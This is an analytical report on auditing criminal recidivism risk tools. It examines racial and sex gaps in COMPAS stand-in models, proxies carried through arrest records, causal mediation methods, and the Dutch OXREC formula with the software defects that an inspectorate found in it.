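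The size of the gaps is also uncertain. The bands in the regional plots show how much individual curves differ within a group, not the margin of error for the difference between Black and white defendants. That margin can be wide in small groups. For example, if a group contained 300 Black and 100 white defendants and about half of each had a high score, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be about 11 percentage points. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) develops tests for small groups and applies them to combinations of race, age and sex in the COMPAS data. A similar test on the four groups would show whether the gaps could be due to chance.

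### Why the gaps may be largest in the middle

The gaps are larger in the two groups with less extreme predictions. The other two groups are older people with short records, who nearly all have low predictions, and younger people with long records, who mostly have high ones.

A model could produce this pattern even if race had the same weight for everyone. Suppose being Black adds 0.5 to the log odds of a high score, whatever the person's age or record. The starting values below are invented.

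| Group | Chance if white | Chance if Black | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, short record | 5% | 8% | 3 |
| Younger, short record | 40% | 52% | 12 |
| Older, long record | 50% | 62% | 12 |
| Younger, long record | 90% | 94% | 4 |

The gap is largest near 50% because a probability already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. GADGET would find an interaction here because it compares changes in the predictions themselves, even though the model would contain no special rule about older Black defendants with long records.

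The regional gaps would still matter if this were the explanation. A small shift in the prediction can change the label of a defendant near the boundary between a low and a high score, and GADGET correctly identifies such people. But this possibility weakens any claim that the model had learned a specific prejudice against these two groups. An auditor could check by repeating the analysis on log odds, where equal gaps would point to one constant effect and unequal gaps would be evidence of a true difference in how the model weighs race.

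### A stand-in's use of race is not COMPAS's use of race

Herbinger and colleagues state that they cannot draw conclusions about COMPAS itself, because they analysed a model fitted to its scores. Besides approximating COMPAS imperfectly, that model, a support vector machine, had race and sex as inputs, while the published outlines of COMPAS have no term for either. If those outlines are complete, changing only a person's race would not change their COMPAS score, and the ICE curve for race would be flat in all four groups.

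The stand-in could still show gaps because it lacked the questionnaire answers on topics such as work and education. Like the transparent copies, it may attribute the effect of those answers to race. If Black and white defendants differed in employment only among people over 32 with long records, the gap would appear only in that group. The gap would then show the auditor for which defendants the missing answers matter most.

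Another well-fitting model might not show the gaps. The earlier range analysis of these defendants found that some models could reproduce the violence scores about as well without relying on race or sex. Herbinger and colleagues accept that results may differ between models and leave the question to future work. Repeating GADGET on many good models would show whether the four groups and their gaps are a stable feature of the scores.

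### Comparing the gaps with recorded outcomes

Herbinger and colleagues suggest that the gaps might come from a "potentially learned bias". To assess this, an auditor needs to know whether the recorded outcomes differ in the same places. Xiong and Gao (2026), in *Technical Report*, analysed actual reoffending within two years in the COMPAS data. They built a simulation in which race, sex and age affect the outcome both directly and through prior offences and the type of charge. They then drew a new value for one characteristic at random, kept everything else that was random the same, and compared the outcomes. Their measure is

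ξ = Var(Y − Y′) / [2 × Var(Y)]

where Y is the original outcome and Y′ is the outcome after the change. It is 0 if the characteristic never matters, and 1 if changing it alters the outcome as much as replacing the person with an unrelated one.

| Characteristic | Under 25 | 25 to 45 | Over 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.035 | 0.049 | 0.100 |
| Sex | 0.103 | 0.019 | 0.026 |

Race mattered most among the oldest defendants and least among those under 25. The larger racial gap in predicted scores for people over 32 with long records may therefore partly reflect a real difference in recorded reoffending. The results give less support to this explanation for the gap among younger people with short records.

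The comparison is only approximate. Xiong and Gao include the effect race has through the criminal record, while GADGET compares people with the same record, so part of the effect of race they found among older defendants could come from longer records. They also studied all reoffending, not just violent reoffending, and used different age groups.

The two analyses seem to conflict on sex. Xiong and Gao's regression coefficients imply that, among people under 25, the odds of reoffending were about 55% lower for Black women and 62% lower for white women than for men of the same race. Between 25 and 45, the odds were 46% lower for Black women but only 4% lower for white women. These are rough estimates from small groups, and the regression does not account for women's records. But the stand-in gave women slightly higher predictions than men with the same features. If the larger gap among young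 people with short records also reflects higher predictions for women, COMPAS rated women as riskier than men in an age group where they reoffended much less.

The regional results therefore give more reason to investigate the treatment of young women than to conclude that COMPAS learned a racial bias. For race, at least one of the two larger gaps may reflect the recorded outcomes. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) reports that Black men under 27 had the highest average rate of recorded reoffending in the COMPAS data, and warns that a model may learn and reproduce that pattern. The recorded rate cannot show how much of the pattern comes from behaviour and how much from policing.

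### Evidence that would show learned bias

To find the source of a racial gap, an auditor would have to compare scores, arrests and offending within each of the four groups. The table shows how to interpret the main possibilities when Black defendants have higher scores than white defendants of the same age and record.

| More new arrests among Black defendants? | More offending among Black defendants? | Most likely explanation for the higher scores |
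|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The scores follow a difference in behaviour |
| Yes | No | The scores match a distortion in the arrest records |
| No | No | The scores add a gap of their own, directly or through proxies |

Anyone with the Broward County data can fill in the first column by training an outcome model on the same five features, dividing the defendants into the same four groups and comparing the racial gaps in the model's predictions with those in the scores. The second column requires evidence from outside the justice system, such as surveys of offending among people of similar age and criminal history.

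Even a clear result in the second row would not prove that COMPAS learned the distortion from data. The new arrests in Broward County happened after the defendants received their scores, so they cannot have been in the data behind those scores. To show learning, the auditor would have to find the same distortion in the records that the company used to develop COMPAS. The auditor could also refit the formula after correcting those records. If the regional gaps shrank, that would be good evidence that the distortion had caused them.

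GADGET works on any model the auditor can query, so a county with access to the real formula would not need a stand-in. The county could run the analysis on the questionnaire answers, find the groups in which work, education or drug use changes the score most, and check how those answers differ by race and sex within each group.

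## Race carried by the criminal record: proxies, causal paths and unequal arrests

Most of the COMPAS audits held the criminal record fixed, so they could not measure how much of race's influence passes through it. The central example is the number of prior offences, which strongly predicts a new arrest, differs between racial groups, and depends partly on where police look.

An auditor therefore has to find out how large that influence is and how much of the racial difference in records comes from policing rather than conduct.

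### Removing race from the other features

The method of Adler and colleagues, which alters the other features until they no longer reveal race, can measure indirect influence through the record. For prior offences, it has four steps:

1. Rank the people within each racial group by their number of prior offences.
2. At each rank, take the median of the groups' numbers. With two groups, this is the midpoint.
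3. Give that number to everyone at that rank, whatever their race.
4. Run the unchanged model on the altered data and compare the results.

The altered number at rank u is the median over groups x of Fₓ⁻¹(u), the number of prior offences at rank u in group x.

Suppose a tool flags everyone with two or more prior offences, and an auditor applies the procedure to eight defendants.

| Rank within group | White defendant's priors | Black defendant's priors | Altered number for both |
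|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Highest | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Before the change, the tool flags three Black defendants and one white defendant. Afterwards it flags two of each. Two of the eight labels have changed, so the influence of race is 0.25. Shuffling race would change nothing, because race is not an input. The procedure preserves each defendant's rank within their racial group, so the tool still has some information about who has the longer record, which deleting the feature would remove.

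The example uses the version of the method that Adler and colleagues call consistency, which counts changed labels. This version suits risk tools better than the main one, which measures loss of accuracy, because it does not use recorded arrests as the ground truth.

Adler and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which three features carried the same information in different forms. A decision tree used only one of them. Altering the data to hide either of the other two still cut the tree's accuracy to about 50%, the same as guessing. An older method that randomised features detected only the one the tree used.

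Adler and colleagues had no access to the COMPAS formula, so they trained a decision tree and a support vector machine to predict whether a defendant's score was low, medium or high. The ten features included race, age, juvenile record and number of prior offences. Both models were about 63% accurate. Removing race lowered the decision tree's accuracy by 24 percentage points but the support vector machine's by only 6, so the two models differed widely in how much they relied on race, as in the earlier analysis of the range of good models. Adler and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration, not as a finding about how COMPAS works.

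They also generated 69 if-then rules that predicted the scores, 36 of which mentioned race. They then looked for versions of each rule with altered features that were almost as good, within 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. Only 18 rules still had to mention race, but race still had some influence on 50 rules through at least one feature. Counting the rules that mention race would therefore have overstated direct reliance on race and missed much of the indirect reliance.

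The method can't separate direct from indirect influence when race is an input, as it was in these stand-ins, because it removes both at once. It also alters one feature at a time, so age and prior offences might each reveal nothing about race after the change but still reveal it together. Adler and colleagues accept that some influence may remain. Most importantly for the criminal record, the result doesn't depend on why the records differ. In the example, the influence would be 0.25 whether the Black defendants had committed more offences or police had arrested them more often for the same conduct.

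### Following the paths from race to a prediction

Causal path analysis tries to separate these routes. The analyst draws a diagram in which an arrow from one item to another means that changing the first would change the second. A simple diagram for a risk tool contains race, criminal record and prediction. The direct path goes straight from race to the prediction, while the indirect path goes from race to the record and then to the prediction.

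Suppose Black defendants have on average 1.5 more prior offences than white defendants because of their race, and a tool adds 1 point for each prior offence and 0.5 points for being Black. The direct effect of race on the score is 0.5 points, the indirect effect through prior offences is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 points, and the total effect is 2 points. An auditor who compares only people with equal records measures only the direct effect.

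More generally, let Y(b, r) be the prediction for a person of race b with record r, and let R(b) be the record that the person would have had if their race were b. With 0 for white and 1 for Black,

direct effect = average of Y(1, R(0)) − Y(0, R(0))

indirect effect = average of Y(0, R(1)) − Y(0, R(0))

The first formula changes race but keeps the record that the person would have had as a white defendant. The second does the reverse.

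Nobody can run the experiment these formulas describe, and it is not obvious what changing someone's race would involve. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) uses COMPAS data to divide racial differences in recorded reoffending along such paths. It treats the result as a description of how the differences are distributed rather than a causal effect of race, and most path analyses of race can sensibly be read the same way.

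### What Causal ANOVA explains

Xiong and Gao, whose results by age group appeared earlier, call their method Causal ANOVA. In their diagram, race, sex and age affect reoffending directly and through prior offences and the type of charge. The table gives each characteristic's share of the variation in reoffending across all ages, and shows how the shares change when a different diagram or model is used.

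| Version of the analysis | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full diagram | 0.128 | 0.050 | 0.034 |
| Prior offences left out | 0.079 | 0.061 | 0.031 |
| Prior offences and charge left out | 0.090 | 0.056 | 0.032 |
| Full diagram, simpler linear model | 0.034 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

In the main analysis, the three characteristics together account for 0.166 of the variation, which is less than the sum of their shares because their effects partly depend on one another. The single figure for race does not show the rise with age in the earlier results.

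These figures describe recorded reoffending. The analysis does not use the COMPAS score, so 0.050 does not measure how much COMPAS relies on race. If Broward County had replaced COMPAS with a tool that ignored both race and criminal record, and the new arrests had stayed the same, race's share would still be 0.050.

The size of the shares also depends heavily on the model. Race's share is about twelve times smaller in the linear version, although the order of the three characteristics stays the same. Age's share falls when Xiong and Gao leave out the record. They take this as a sign that part of age's effect passes through the record, which is doubtful because leaving prior offences out of the diagram does not block their influence, and the direct arrow then absorbs it. Race's share rose in the same test, which would be strange if the change measured the part that passes through the record.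 The data may add to the uncertainty, since the file of 7,214 people includes nearly a thousand surplus reoffenders.

### When the diagram leaves effects undetermined

A causal diagram may also include common causes, such as birthplace, which is related to race and may affect a person's criminal record. The association that such a cause produces between race and the record is called a spurious effect, because it doesn't come from one affecting the other. If the analyst can't observe the common cause, the same data may fit many different combinations of direct, indirect and spurious effects.

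Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, estimated a range of possible effects in this situation instead of a single value. They used an algorithm to find causal diagrams compatible with the COMPAS data and ruled out implausible ones, such as any in which a criminal record changes someone's age. They then sampled thousands of versions of the hidden causes that could have produced the data, calculated the effects in each, and reported the range that contained 95% of the results.

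Unlike Xiong and Gao, they studied the COMPAS score. They reduced every variable to two values, such as whether the score was above 5 and whether the defendant had more than two prior offences. About 49% of Black defendants and 24% of all others scored above 5, a gap of 25 percentage points.

The researchers' final diagram has no causal path from race to the score, either directly or through the criminal record. The direct and indirect effects of race are therefore zero by construction, and the whole gap, which ranges from 23 to 28 points, counts as spurious. For race, the method does little more than relabel the observed gap. If the researchers had drawn an arrow from race to prior offences, as Xiong and Gao did, some of the gap could have counted as an indirect effect.

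For sex, even the direction of the indirect effect is unclear from the data. Being male could, through the record and the charge, lower the chance of a high score by as much as 6 points or raise it by as much as 17.

Rho and colleagues point out that, under their diagram, COMPAS passes a common fairness test because a person's prediction would not change if only their race had been different. They still regard the 25-point gap as evidence of racial bias, because an algorithm can pick up hidden factors such as postcode from its inputs. They also acknowledge that a different search algorithm or grouping of the variables could produce a different diagram. An auditor who reports path effects should therefore give them for each plausible diagram, especially those with and without the arrow from race to the record.

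### Simulating the offences behind the arrests

Even the right diagram would not show whether an arrow from race to the record runs through conduct or through policing. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* describes an attempt to estimate the effect of unequal enforcement on four published scores:

- **NCA**, the part of the Public Safety Assessment that predicts a new arrest;
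- **NVCA**, the part that predicts a new violent arrest;
- **VPRAI**, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument;
- **OGRS3**, the third version of the Offender Group Reconviction Scale, from England and Wales.

None of the four tools uses race as an input. The researchers used court records from Harris County, Texas, covering 1992 to 2012, to calculate scores for 10,000 people. They first compared Black and white people of the same sex and age group who had similar numbers of arrests for each type of offence.

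They then estimated how many offences had not led to an arrest. For drug offences and drunk driving, they used a national survey in which people report their own conduct and arrests. For violence and property crime, they used a survey of victims. The calculation is

offences = arrests / arrest rate

If a group had 50 arrests for an offence and the arrest rate was 5%, it would have committed 1,000 offences, 950 of them unrecorded. The researchers assigned the unrecorded offences at random within each group, giving people with more arrests for an offence a greater chance of being assigned more offences of that type. They then matched people again, using both recorded and simulated offences.

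The table shows how much higher Black people scored than matched white people, as a percentage of each score's range.

| Score | Matched on arrests | Matched on arrests and simulated offences | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | 1.1 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| NVCA | 0.9 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| OGRS3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| VPRAI | 2.8 | 10.7 | 8.0 |

The NCA runs from 1 to 6, so a gap of 7.1% is 0.36 points. This is equivalent to about one Black person in three scoring a full level higher than a white person with the same simulated conduct. Matching on arrests alone hid most of this gap.

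The increase was larger for men than for women because the surveys showed wider racial gaps in arrest rates among men. For the NCA, it was 8.3 percentage points for men aged 18 to 29 and 7.1 for older men, compared with 1.7 for younger women and 3.8 for older women. The figure for younger women is smaller than its margin of error.

The violent-offence score (NVCA) probably moved less than the NCA because it depends more on violent crime. The surveys showed that Black men were more likely than white men to be arrested for drug offences and drunk driving, and those arrests affect the NCA more than the NVCA. The type of offence can't be the whole explanation, though, because OGRS3 covers offending in general and moved about as little as the NVCA. The NVCA also gives points for pending charges and past convictions of any kind, so unequal drug enforcement can still raise it.

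The direction of these results follows from the arrest rates the researchers put in, and the simulation mainly adds an estimate of size. That estimate changed fairly little when they varied their assumptions about who had committed the unrecorded offences. But they applied national arrest rates to a single county, and local rates could be quite different. When they multiplied the arrest rates for Black people by five, the NCA gap doubled to 14.2%. Comparisons between Hispanic and non-Hispanic white people showed no similar increase, but these are less reliable because the researchers could not estimate separate arrest rates for Hispanic people from the victim survey.

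### Arrests for violence

Many researchers treat arrests for violence as a fairer measure of offending than other arrests, partly because police have less discretion over them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* tests that assumption with about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 American states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident involved one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white.

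| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

Arrest records for robbery and assault are distorted in the opposite direction from those for drug offences. They may leave out more offences by Black offenders than by white ones.

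Much of the difference comes from location. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest and 89% of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, the arrest rate was 54% and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but the combined figures show a gap of 15 percentage points. The researchers suggest that police may put less effort into investigating crimes with Black victims, or that communities that distrust the police may cooperate less, but they could not settle the matter with their data.

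Among assaults committed in similar circumstances, the offender's race made little difference to the chance of arrest, and the direction of that difference varied with the sample of crimes. The data also exclude unreported crimes. Arrests for violent crimes may therefore measure conduct better than drug arrests do, but they are not neutral. An auditor who corrected every type of arrest in the same direction could make some scores less accurate.

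### Why the curve for prior offences looks normal

A feature-effect curve can't reveal this kind of distortion. Suppose everyone in a county offends equally often, but half the residents live where the yearly chance of arrest is 40% and the other half where it is 10%. A model predicts next year's arrests from how many of the past two years included an arrest.

| Years with an arrest in the past two | Predicted chance of an arrest next year |
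|---|---|
| 0 | 19% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 2 | 38% |

The model is as accurate as any model with that input could be. Its predicted risk rises steadily with past arrests, as most people would expect, but the reason is that residents with more arrests are more likely to live in the heavily policed area. Past arrests are unrelated to conduct here, because all the residents behave identically. Even so, the average predicted risk is 28% for residents of that area and 22% for the others.

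Suppose instead that police treat everyone alike, but half of the residents offend more often, so that their yearly chance of arrest is 40% and everyone else's is 10%. The arrest data would look the same, and so would the model and its curve. ICE curves, partial dependence and SHAP values all describe the model, so none of them could distinguish the two counties. Comparing the predictions with later arrests would not help either, because they would match in both counties.

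An auditor needs evidence that does not come from arrest records to distinguish the two cases. Surveys in which people report their own offences can cover crimes without a direct victim, such as drug use. But respondents may lie, and household surveys miss people in prison and many who are homeless. Victim surveys cover assault and theft, but rely on the victim's impression of the offender's race. A few offences can be measured directly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that estimated speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that, for the same amount of speeding, police issued tickets at different rates in different neighbourhoods.

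All of these sources describe groups. To correct an individual's record, an auditor would need long-term data on what the same people did and when police arrested them, and no such data exist for a large adult population.

An auditor who lacks outside evidence can still test how much a conclusion depends on assumptions about what that evidence would show. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues did this with 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, simulating later offending under a range of assumptions. Whether neighbourhood information improved predictions of offending depended on how they assumed it was related to conduct, as in their fully simulated example. They also suggest collecting better outcome data for a small sample, which may be enough to choose between features even if it is too small to train a model.

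### The dispute over prior offences as an input

The first argument for using prior offences is that they help with prediction. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, treat them as a "business necessity", an input that a tool may use even though it is related to race. In their analysis of COMPAS data, they allow race to affect the prediction through prior offences but not directly. They point out that as long as prior offences are related to race, a tool can't make its predictions independent of race without giving them up.

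There is also evidence that some records reflect conduct reasonably well. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* cites studies in which the racial make-up of violent offenders, as victims described them, roughly matched that of the people police arrested. This evidence better supports counting violent offences than counting every arrest.

The main objection is that a record does not measure the same conduct for everyone. Allowing the whole path from race to prior offences therefore also allows the part that comes from policing. A more detailed diagram would replace the arrow from race to the record with two routes, one through offending and one through enforcement. Someone could reasonably accept the first route and reject the second. But since nobody observes all offending, a tool that receives only the total number of arrests can't use one route without the other.

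This objection is strongest for drug offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite evidence that Black and Hispanic people who commit these offences are substantially more likely to be arrested than white people who do. Yet many tools count any new arrest as reoffending. Predictive policing could make the problem worse by sending more officers to places that already have many arrests.

Even someone who accepts prior offences as an input should check how much weight they carry. Suppose each prior offence raises the chance of a new arrest by 5 percentage points, and being Black raises it by a further 4 because of heavier policing. Half of the defendants are Black, and they average two more prior offences than the other defendants. The standard deviation of prior offences among all defendants is 2. If the developer deletes race and refits a linear model, the weight of each prior offence rises from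 5 to 5.5 points. The extra half point is part of the effect of race, now attributed to prior offences, and it raises the score of everyone with a long record, including white defendants.

Edström and colleagues found similar shifts in simulations when they removed a protected characteristic's direct effect without preserving the weights of the allowed features. Their method penalises a model both for using the protected characteristic directly and for changing the effects of allowed features. On COMPAS data, it kept the effects of prior offences and type of charge closer to their original values than the alternatives did, but left race, sex and age with slightly more direct influence. Because the method preserves weights learned from the records, it cannot correct distortions in those records.

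One compromise is to give less weight to arrests for offences such as drug possession, where the chance of arrest is likely to differ greatly between groups, as *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* recommends. This could change individual scores considerably. For example, a 30-year-old with no pending charges or missed hearings, whose only conviction is a drug misdemeanour that led to a jail sentence, gets 1 point on the NCA for the conviction and 2 for the jail sentence. These points convert to a scaled score of 3. If the drug conviction were not counted, the score would be 1, while someone with the same history for theft would still score 3.

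Discounting drug offences would probably make the tool look less accurate at predicting arrests of any kind, because some of those arrests would be for drugs. The developer could instead train and test it on violent arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe a trade-off in which data on violent arrests are more meaningful but scarcer.

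## The Dutch probation formula OXREC: an audit with the full model in hand

The formula of OXREC, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, is public, whereas everyone who audited COMPAS from outside had to guess at part of its formula. Researchers at the University of Oxford fitted OXREC to the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, and the three Dutch probation organisations adopted it in 2018. They used it more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, according to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an investigation report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid). The inspectors could read the program code as well as the formula, and they interviewed staff who use the tool.

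A probation officer answers 13 questions about a suspect or convicted person. The questions cover age, sex, marital status, education, work, income, neighbourhood, alcohol abuse, drug abuse, mental disorder, time in detention and two items on violent convictions. OXREC then estimates the probability of a new conviction for any offence ("general reoffending") and for a violent offence, each within one and two years. The two-year figures determine the risk category.

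| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reoffending | Under 30% | 30 to 49% | 50% or more |
| Violent reoffending | Under 10% | 10 to 29% | 30% or more |

Officers must complete OXREC each time they write advice for a prosecutor or court, and the software copies the percentages and categories into the report. Officers may depart from the result if they give reasons.

### Working out a prediction by hand

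Before the Dutch adopted the tool, its developers tested it on 9,072 Dutch prisoners and 6,329 people on probation, whom they called non-prisoners. Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, give the resulting formulas. All have the form

risk = 1 − S^exp(c × (k + Σβx))

Each answer x has a coefficient β, and Σβx is the sum for one person. Before the adjustment k, S is the share of people with a sum of zero who have not reoffended by the end of the period. The number c shrinks all the coefficients by the same proportion, because the features separated reoffenders from others less sharply in the Netherlands than in Sweden. The constant k stands in for migration background.

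| Two-year formula | S | c | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, prisoners | 0.4450 | 0.8604 | −0.0392 |
| General, non-prisoners | 0.5612 | 0.7741 | −0.0392 |
| Violent, prisoners | 0.7810 | 0.7644 | −0.0107 |
| Violent, non-prisoners | 0.8166 | 0.6884 | −0.0107 |

Joost is an invented man on probation who abuses drugs. In the formula for general reoffending, the coefficient for drug abuse is 0.571. Suppose his other answers add up to −0.60.

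1. His total is −0.60 + 0.571 − 0.0392 = −0.0682.
2. Multiplying by 0.7741 gives −0.0528, and e^−0.0528 is 0.949.
3. His two-year risk is 1 − 0.5612^0.949 = 42.2%, which is medium.

If Joost did not abuse drugs, the same steps would give 29.7%, which is low. Both predictions are points on his ICE curve, and the auditor can draw the rest without a stand-in model.

The formula multiplies the rate of reoffending by e^(0.7741 × 0.571) = 1.56 for anyone on probation who abuses drugs, but the increase in percentage points varies. Drug abuse adds 12.5 points to the risk for Joost but only 6, from 11% to 17%, for someone whose other answers add up to −2.0.

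Direct reliance is just as easy to see from the coefficients. For violent reoffending, the Inspectorate gives a coefficient of −1.364 for being a woman and 0.4117 for drug abuse. OXREC therefore relies directly and heavily on sex. It has no question about ethnicity or migration background, so the debate about those has been about proxies for them.

### The dispute over neighbourhood and income

The probation organisations insisted from the start that the Dutch version contain nothing about ethnicity. They kept a neighbourhood score, which the software derives from a person's postcode and official socioeconomic statistics.

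In June 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a law professor at Maastricht, published a critique in the journal *Nederlands Juristenblad*. He argued that the score could indirectly reveal ethnicity because some Dutch neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec* summarises his position that nobody knew whether the tool amounted to ethnic profiling, and that Dutch courts and probation should stop using it for the time being.

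The minister responsible, Sander Dekker, responded that August in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen (SP) aan de Minister voor Rechtsbescherming* (2020), a record of parliamentary questions. He wrote that the score selects people by socioeconomic status, not by race, ethnicity, religion or origin, and that it makes the predictions more reliable. He was denying direct reliance on these traits, which Van Dijck had not alleged. A feature can measure poverty accurately and still carry information about ethnicity. Dekker also wrote that officers could switch the score off for people in detention or without a fixed address, so the tool could evidently run without it.

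The probation service and Seena Fazel, OXREC's lead developer, replied in the same journal. They repeated that the questions do not cover ethnicity and added that the neighbourhood score has "minimal impact", shifting predictions by 0 to 2% on average.

In February 2026, the Inspectorate largely agreed with Van Dijck and extended the criticism to income. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which publishes standards for risk profiling, lists neighbourhood and income level as likely proxies for race or nationality. Its standards allow an agency to use such features only if, among other conditions, they substantially improve the predictions, no reasonable alternative exists and the benefits outweigh the harm. The probation organisations had never compared OXREC with a version without the two features. The Inspectorate therefore concluded that discrimination law prohibits the current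 use of these features, and noted that the organisations had taken no steps since 2020 to measure or reduce possible discrimination.

This conclusion rests on a list of suspect features and a missing justification. The Inspectorate did not calculate how much the two features raise the scores of people with a migration background, although the public formula makes most of that calculation simple. The developers put the neighbourhood effect at a hazard ratio of 1.03 per decile, so each step towards the most deprived tenth of neighbourhoods multiplies the rate of reoffending by 1.03 in the original model. Suppose the same ratio holds for general reoffending, and people with a migration background live in neighbourhoods that are on average three deciles more deprived than those of other people on probation. For a man like Joost, that difference would raise the prediction from 42.2% to 44.4%.

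The three deciles are invented. To replace them with a real figure, an auditor needs the migration background of the people assessed, which Fazel and colleagues did not extract for the Dutch study. With the same data, an auditor could repeat the calculation for income and check whether people with and without a migration background reoffend as often as predicted. Income and neighbourhood would still not account for all the indirect reliance, because the two items on violent convictions can also be proxies.

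### Testing the small-effect defence

An average shift of 0 to 2 points can understate the effect on some people, because it includes the many who live in middling neighbourhoods and takes no account of the thresholds between categories. The table applies the developers' hazard ratio to Joost as he would be without a drug problem, assuming that his 29.7% is the figure for someone in the fifth decile.

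| Neighbourhood | Two-year risk | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Least deprived tenth | 27.5% | Low |
| Fifth decile | 29.7% | Low |
| Sixth decile | 30.3% | Medium |
| Most deprived tenth | 32.6% | Medium |

Moving one step changes his category, and the full range is 5 points. These figures are still consistent with the developers' average. If the ten deciles were equally common, the typical distance from the middle would be two or three steps, or about 1.4 points for him.

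As a rough estimate, suppose predictions were spread evenly between 10% and 60%, and removing the neighbourhood score changed each by 1 percentage point on average. About 4% of people would then cross one of the two thresholds, or about 1,700 assessments a year.

Whether a changed category matters depends on how officers use it. Their final judgement matched OXREC's category in 78% of cases, although this doesn't show how often the tool changed their minds. Some of the five officers the Inspectorate interviewed called OXREC decisive in doubtful cases. An internal training podcast suggested that when OXREC gives a low risk but the officer thinks the risk is medium, the officer could check whether the percentage is one or two points away from medium and adjust the professional judgement accordingly. The probation service had called a shift of about that size minimal.

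The defence also weakens the case for keeping the score. The human rights standards require a suspect feature to improve predictions substantially, and Dekker had defended the neighbourhood score by saying it made them more reliable. As the Inspectorate pointed out, if the score hardly changes anyone's prediction, it is unlikely to improve accuracy by much. This does not prove that the score is useless, but its defenders need to compare accuracy with and without it, and they have not produced such a comparison. They have not given even an average effect for income.

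### Removing migration background without refitting

The original Swedish model included migration background. The Dutch version instead gives everyone 30.75% of the coefficient for migration background, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners were immigrants. For general reoffending the coefficient is −0.1275, so everyone receives −0.1275 × 0.3075 = −0.0392, which is the constant k in the formula.

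The minus sign is easy to miss, but it means that the original model lowered its predictions for immigrants. It did so because, among Swedish prisoners who matched on the other features, immigrants were slightly less likely to reoffend. The table shows what happens to Joost's prediction, with his drug problem included, if the rest of the Dutch formula stays the same.

| Treatment of migration background | If he has one | If he does not |
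|---|---|---|
| Full coefficient | 40.1% | 43.2% |
| 30.75% for everyone | 42.2% | 42.2% |

The change removes direct reliance. It also makes the prediction 2 points higher for someone with a migration background than the full coefficient would, and 1 point lower for someone without one.

The Inspectorate objected to the method because a regression estimates its coefficients together, adjusting each for the others, so removing one feature properly means re-estimating the rest. Filling in an average is suitable for predicting how many people in a population will reoffend, but it causes errors for individuals. The organisations could have refitted the model when the developers tested it on Dutch data, or later, using the records they had collected since 2018.

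Fazel and colleagues planned to re-estimate individual coefficients only if simpler changes failed. They would first test the Swedish model unchanged, then adjust the baseline S, then add the shrinking factor c. The unchanged model predicted far too much reoffending, because 44% of the Dutch prisoners reoffended within two years, compared with 59% of the Swedish ones. After the researchers adjusted S and added c, the predicted totals matched the observed ones, so they did not re-estimate the coefficients. They added that the average for migration background hardly matters, because adding the same constant for everyone has no effect once the baseline is re-estimated.

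That is correct, but it also shows the limit of their check. Predictions can match the totals even when individual coefficients are wrong for the Netherlands, because errors for different kinds of people can cancel out. The relative weights of drug abuse, income and neighbourhood still come from Swedish prisoners, but the Dutch probation service applies them to people who have never been in prison, including suspects without a conviction. Eleven of the 13 features are also defined differently. In the Swedish data, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children. The tool's AUC for violent reoffending was 0.76 in Sweden and 0.68 among Dutch prisoners, and Fazel and colleagues accept that the changed definitions may have contributed to the drop.

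Refitting is therefore a well-justified way to make the predictions more accurate, but it is less certain to reduce indirect reliance, because proxies can absorb the effect of the deleted feature, as prior offences did in the earlier invented example. Giving everyone the same average value for migration background prevents this, because the other coefficients stay as they were when the model was fitted with that feature included.

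Absorption might even have helped people with a migration background. Since the Swedish coefficient was negative, features more common among immigrants would tend to lose weight in a refit. The weight of neighbourhood would probably change little, because the developers found that its effect stayed the same after adjusting for immigrant status. It is unknown how the weight of income would change, and a refit on Dutch data could give different results for both.

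The second feature missing from the Dutch version is severe mental illness, such as psychosis. The Dutch data did not record it, so the developers treated everyone as if they did not have it. Only 3% of the Swedish prisoners had such an illness, but it increases the predicted risk in the original model. The Inspectorate concluded that people who have one get predictions that are too low. Refitting the model could spread some of the effect over related features, such as drug abuse, but only a question about the illness would let the tool distinguish those who have it.

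### Three defects in the software

The Inspectorate also compared the program code with the published formulas and found three defects:

- The formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were swapped.
- The software treated prisoners who had served less than six months as non-prisoners.
- The coefficient for drug abuse was 0.512 instead of 0.571 for general reoffending.

The code, its version history and the design documents indicated that all three had been there since 2018.

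The swap did the most damage. The table compares Joost with an invented prisoner who has served more than six months and whose answers add up to the same total. For simplicity, the invented prisoner's time in detention adds nothing to that total.

| | Joost, on probation | Long-term prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Published formula | 42%, medium | 53%, high |
| Software | 52%, high | 41%, medium |

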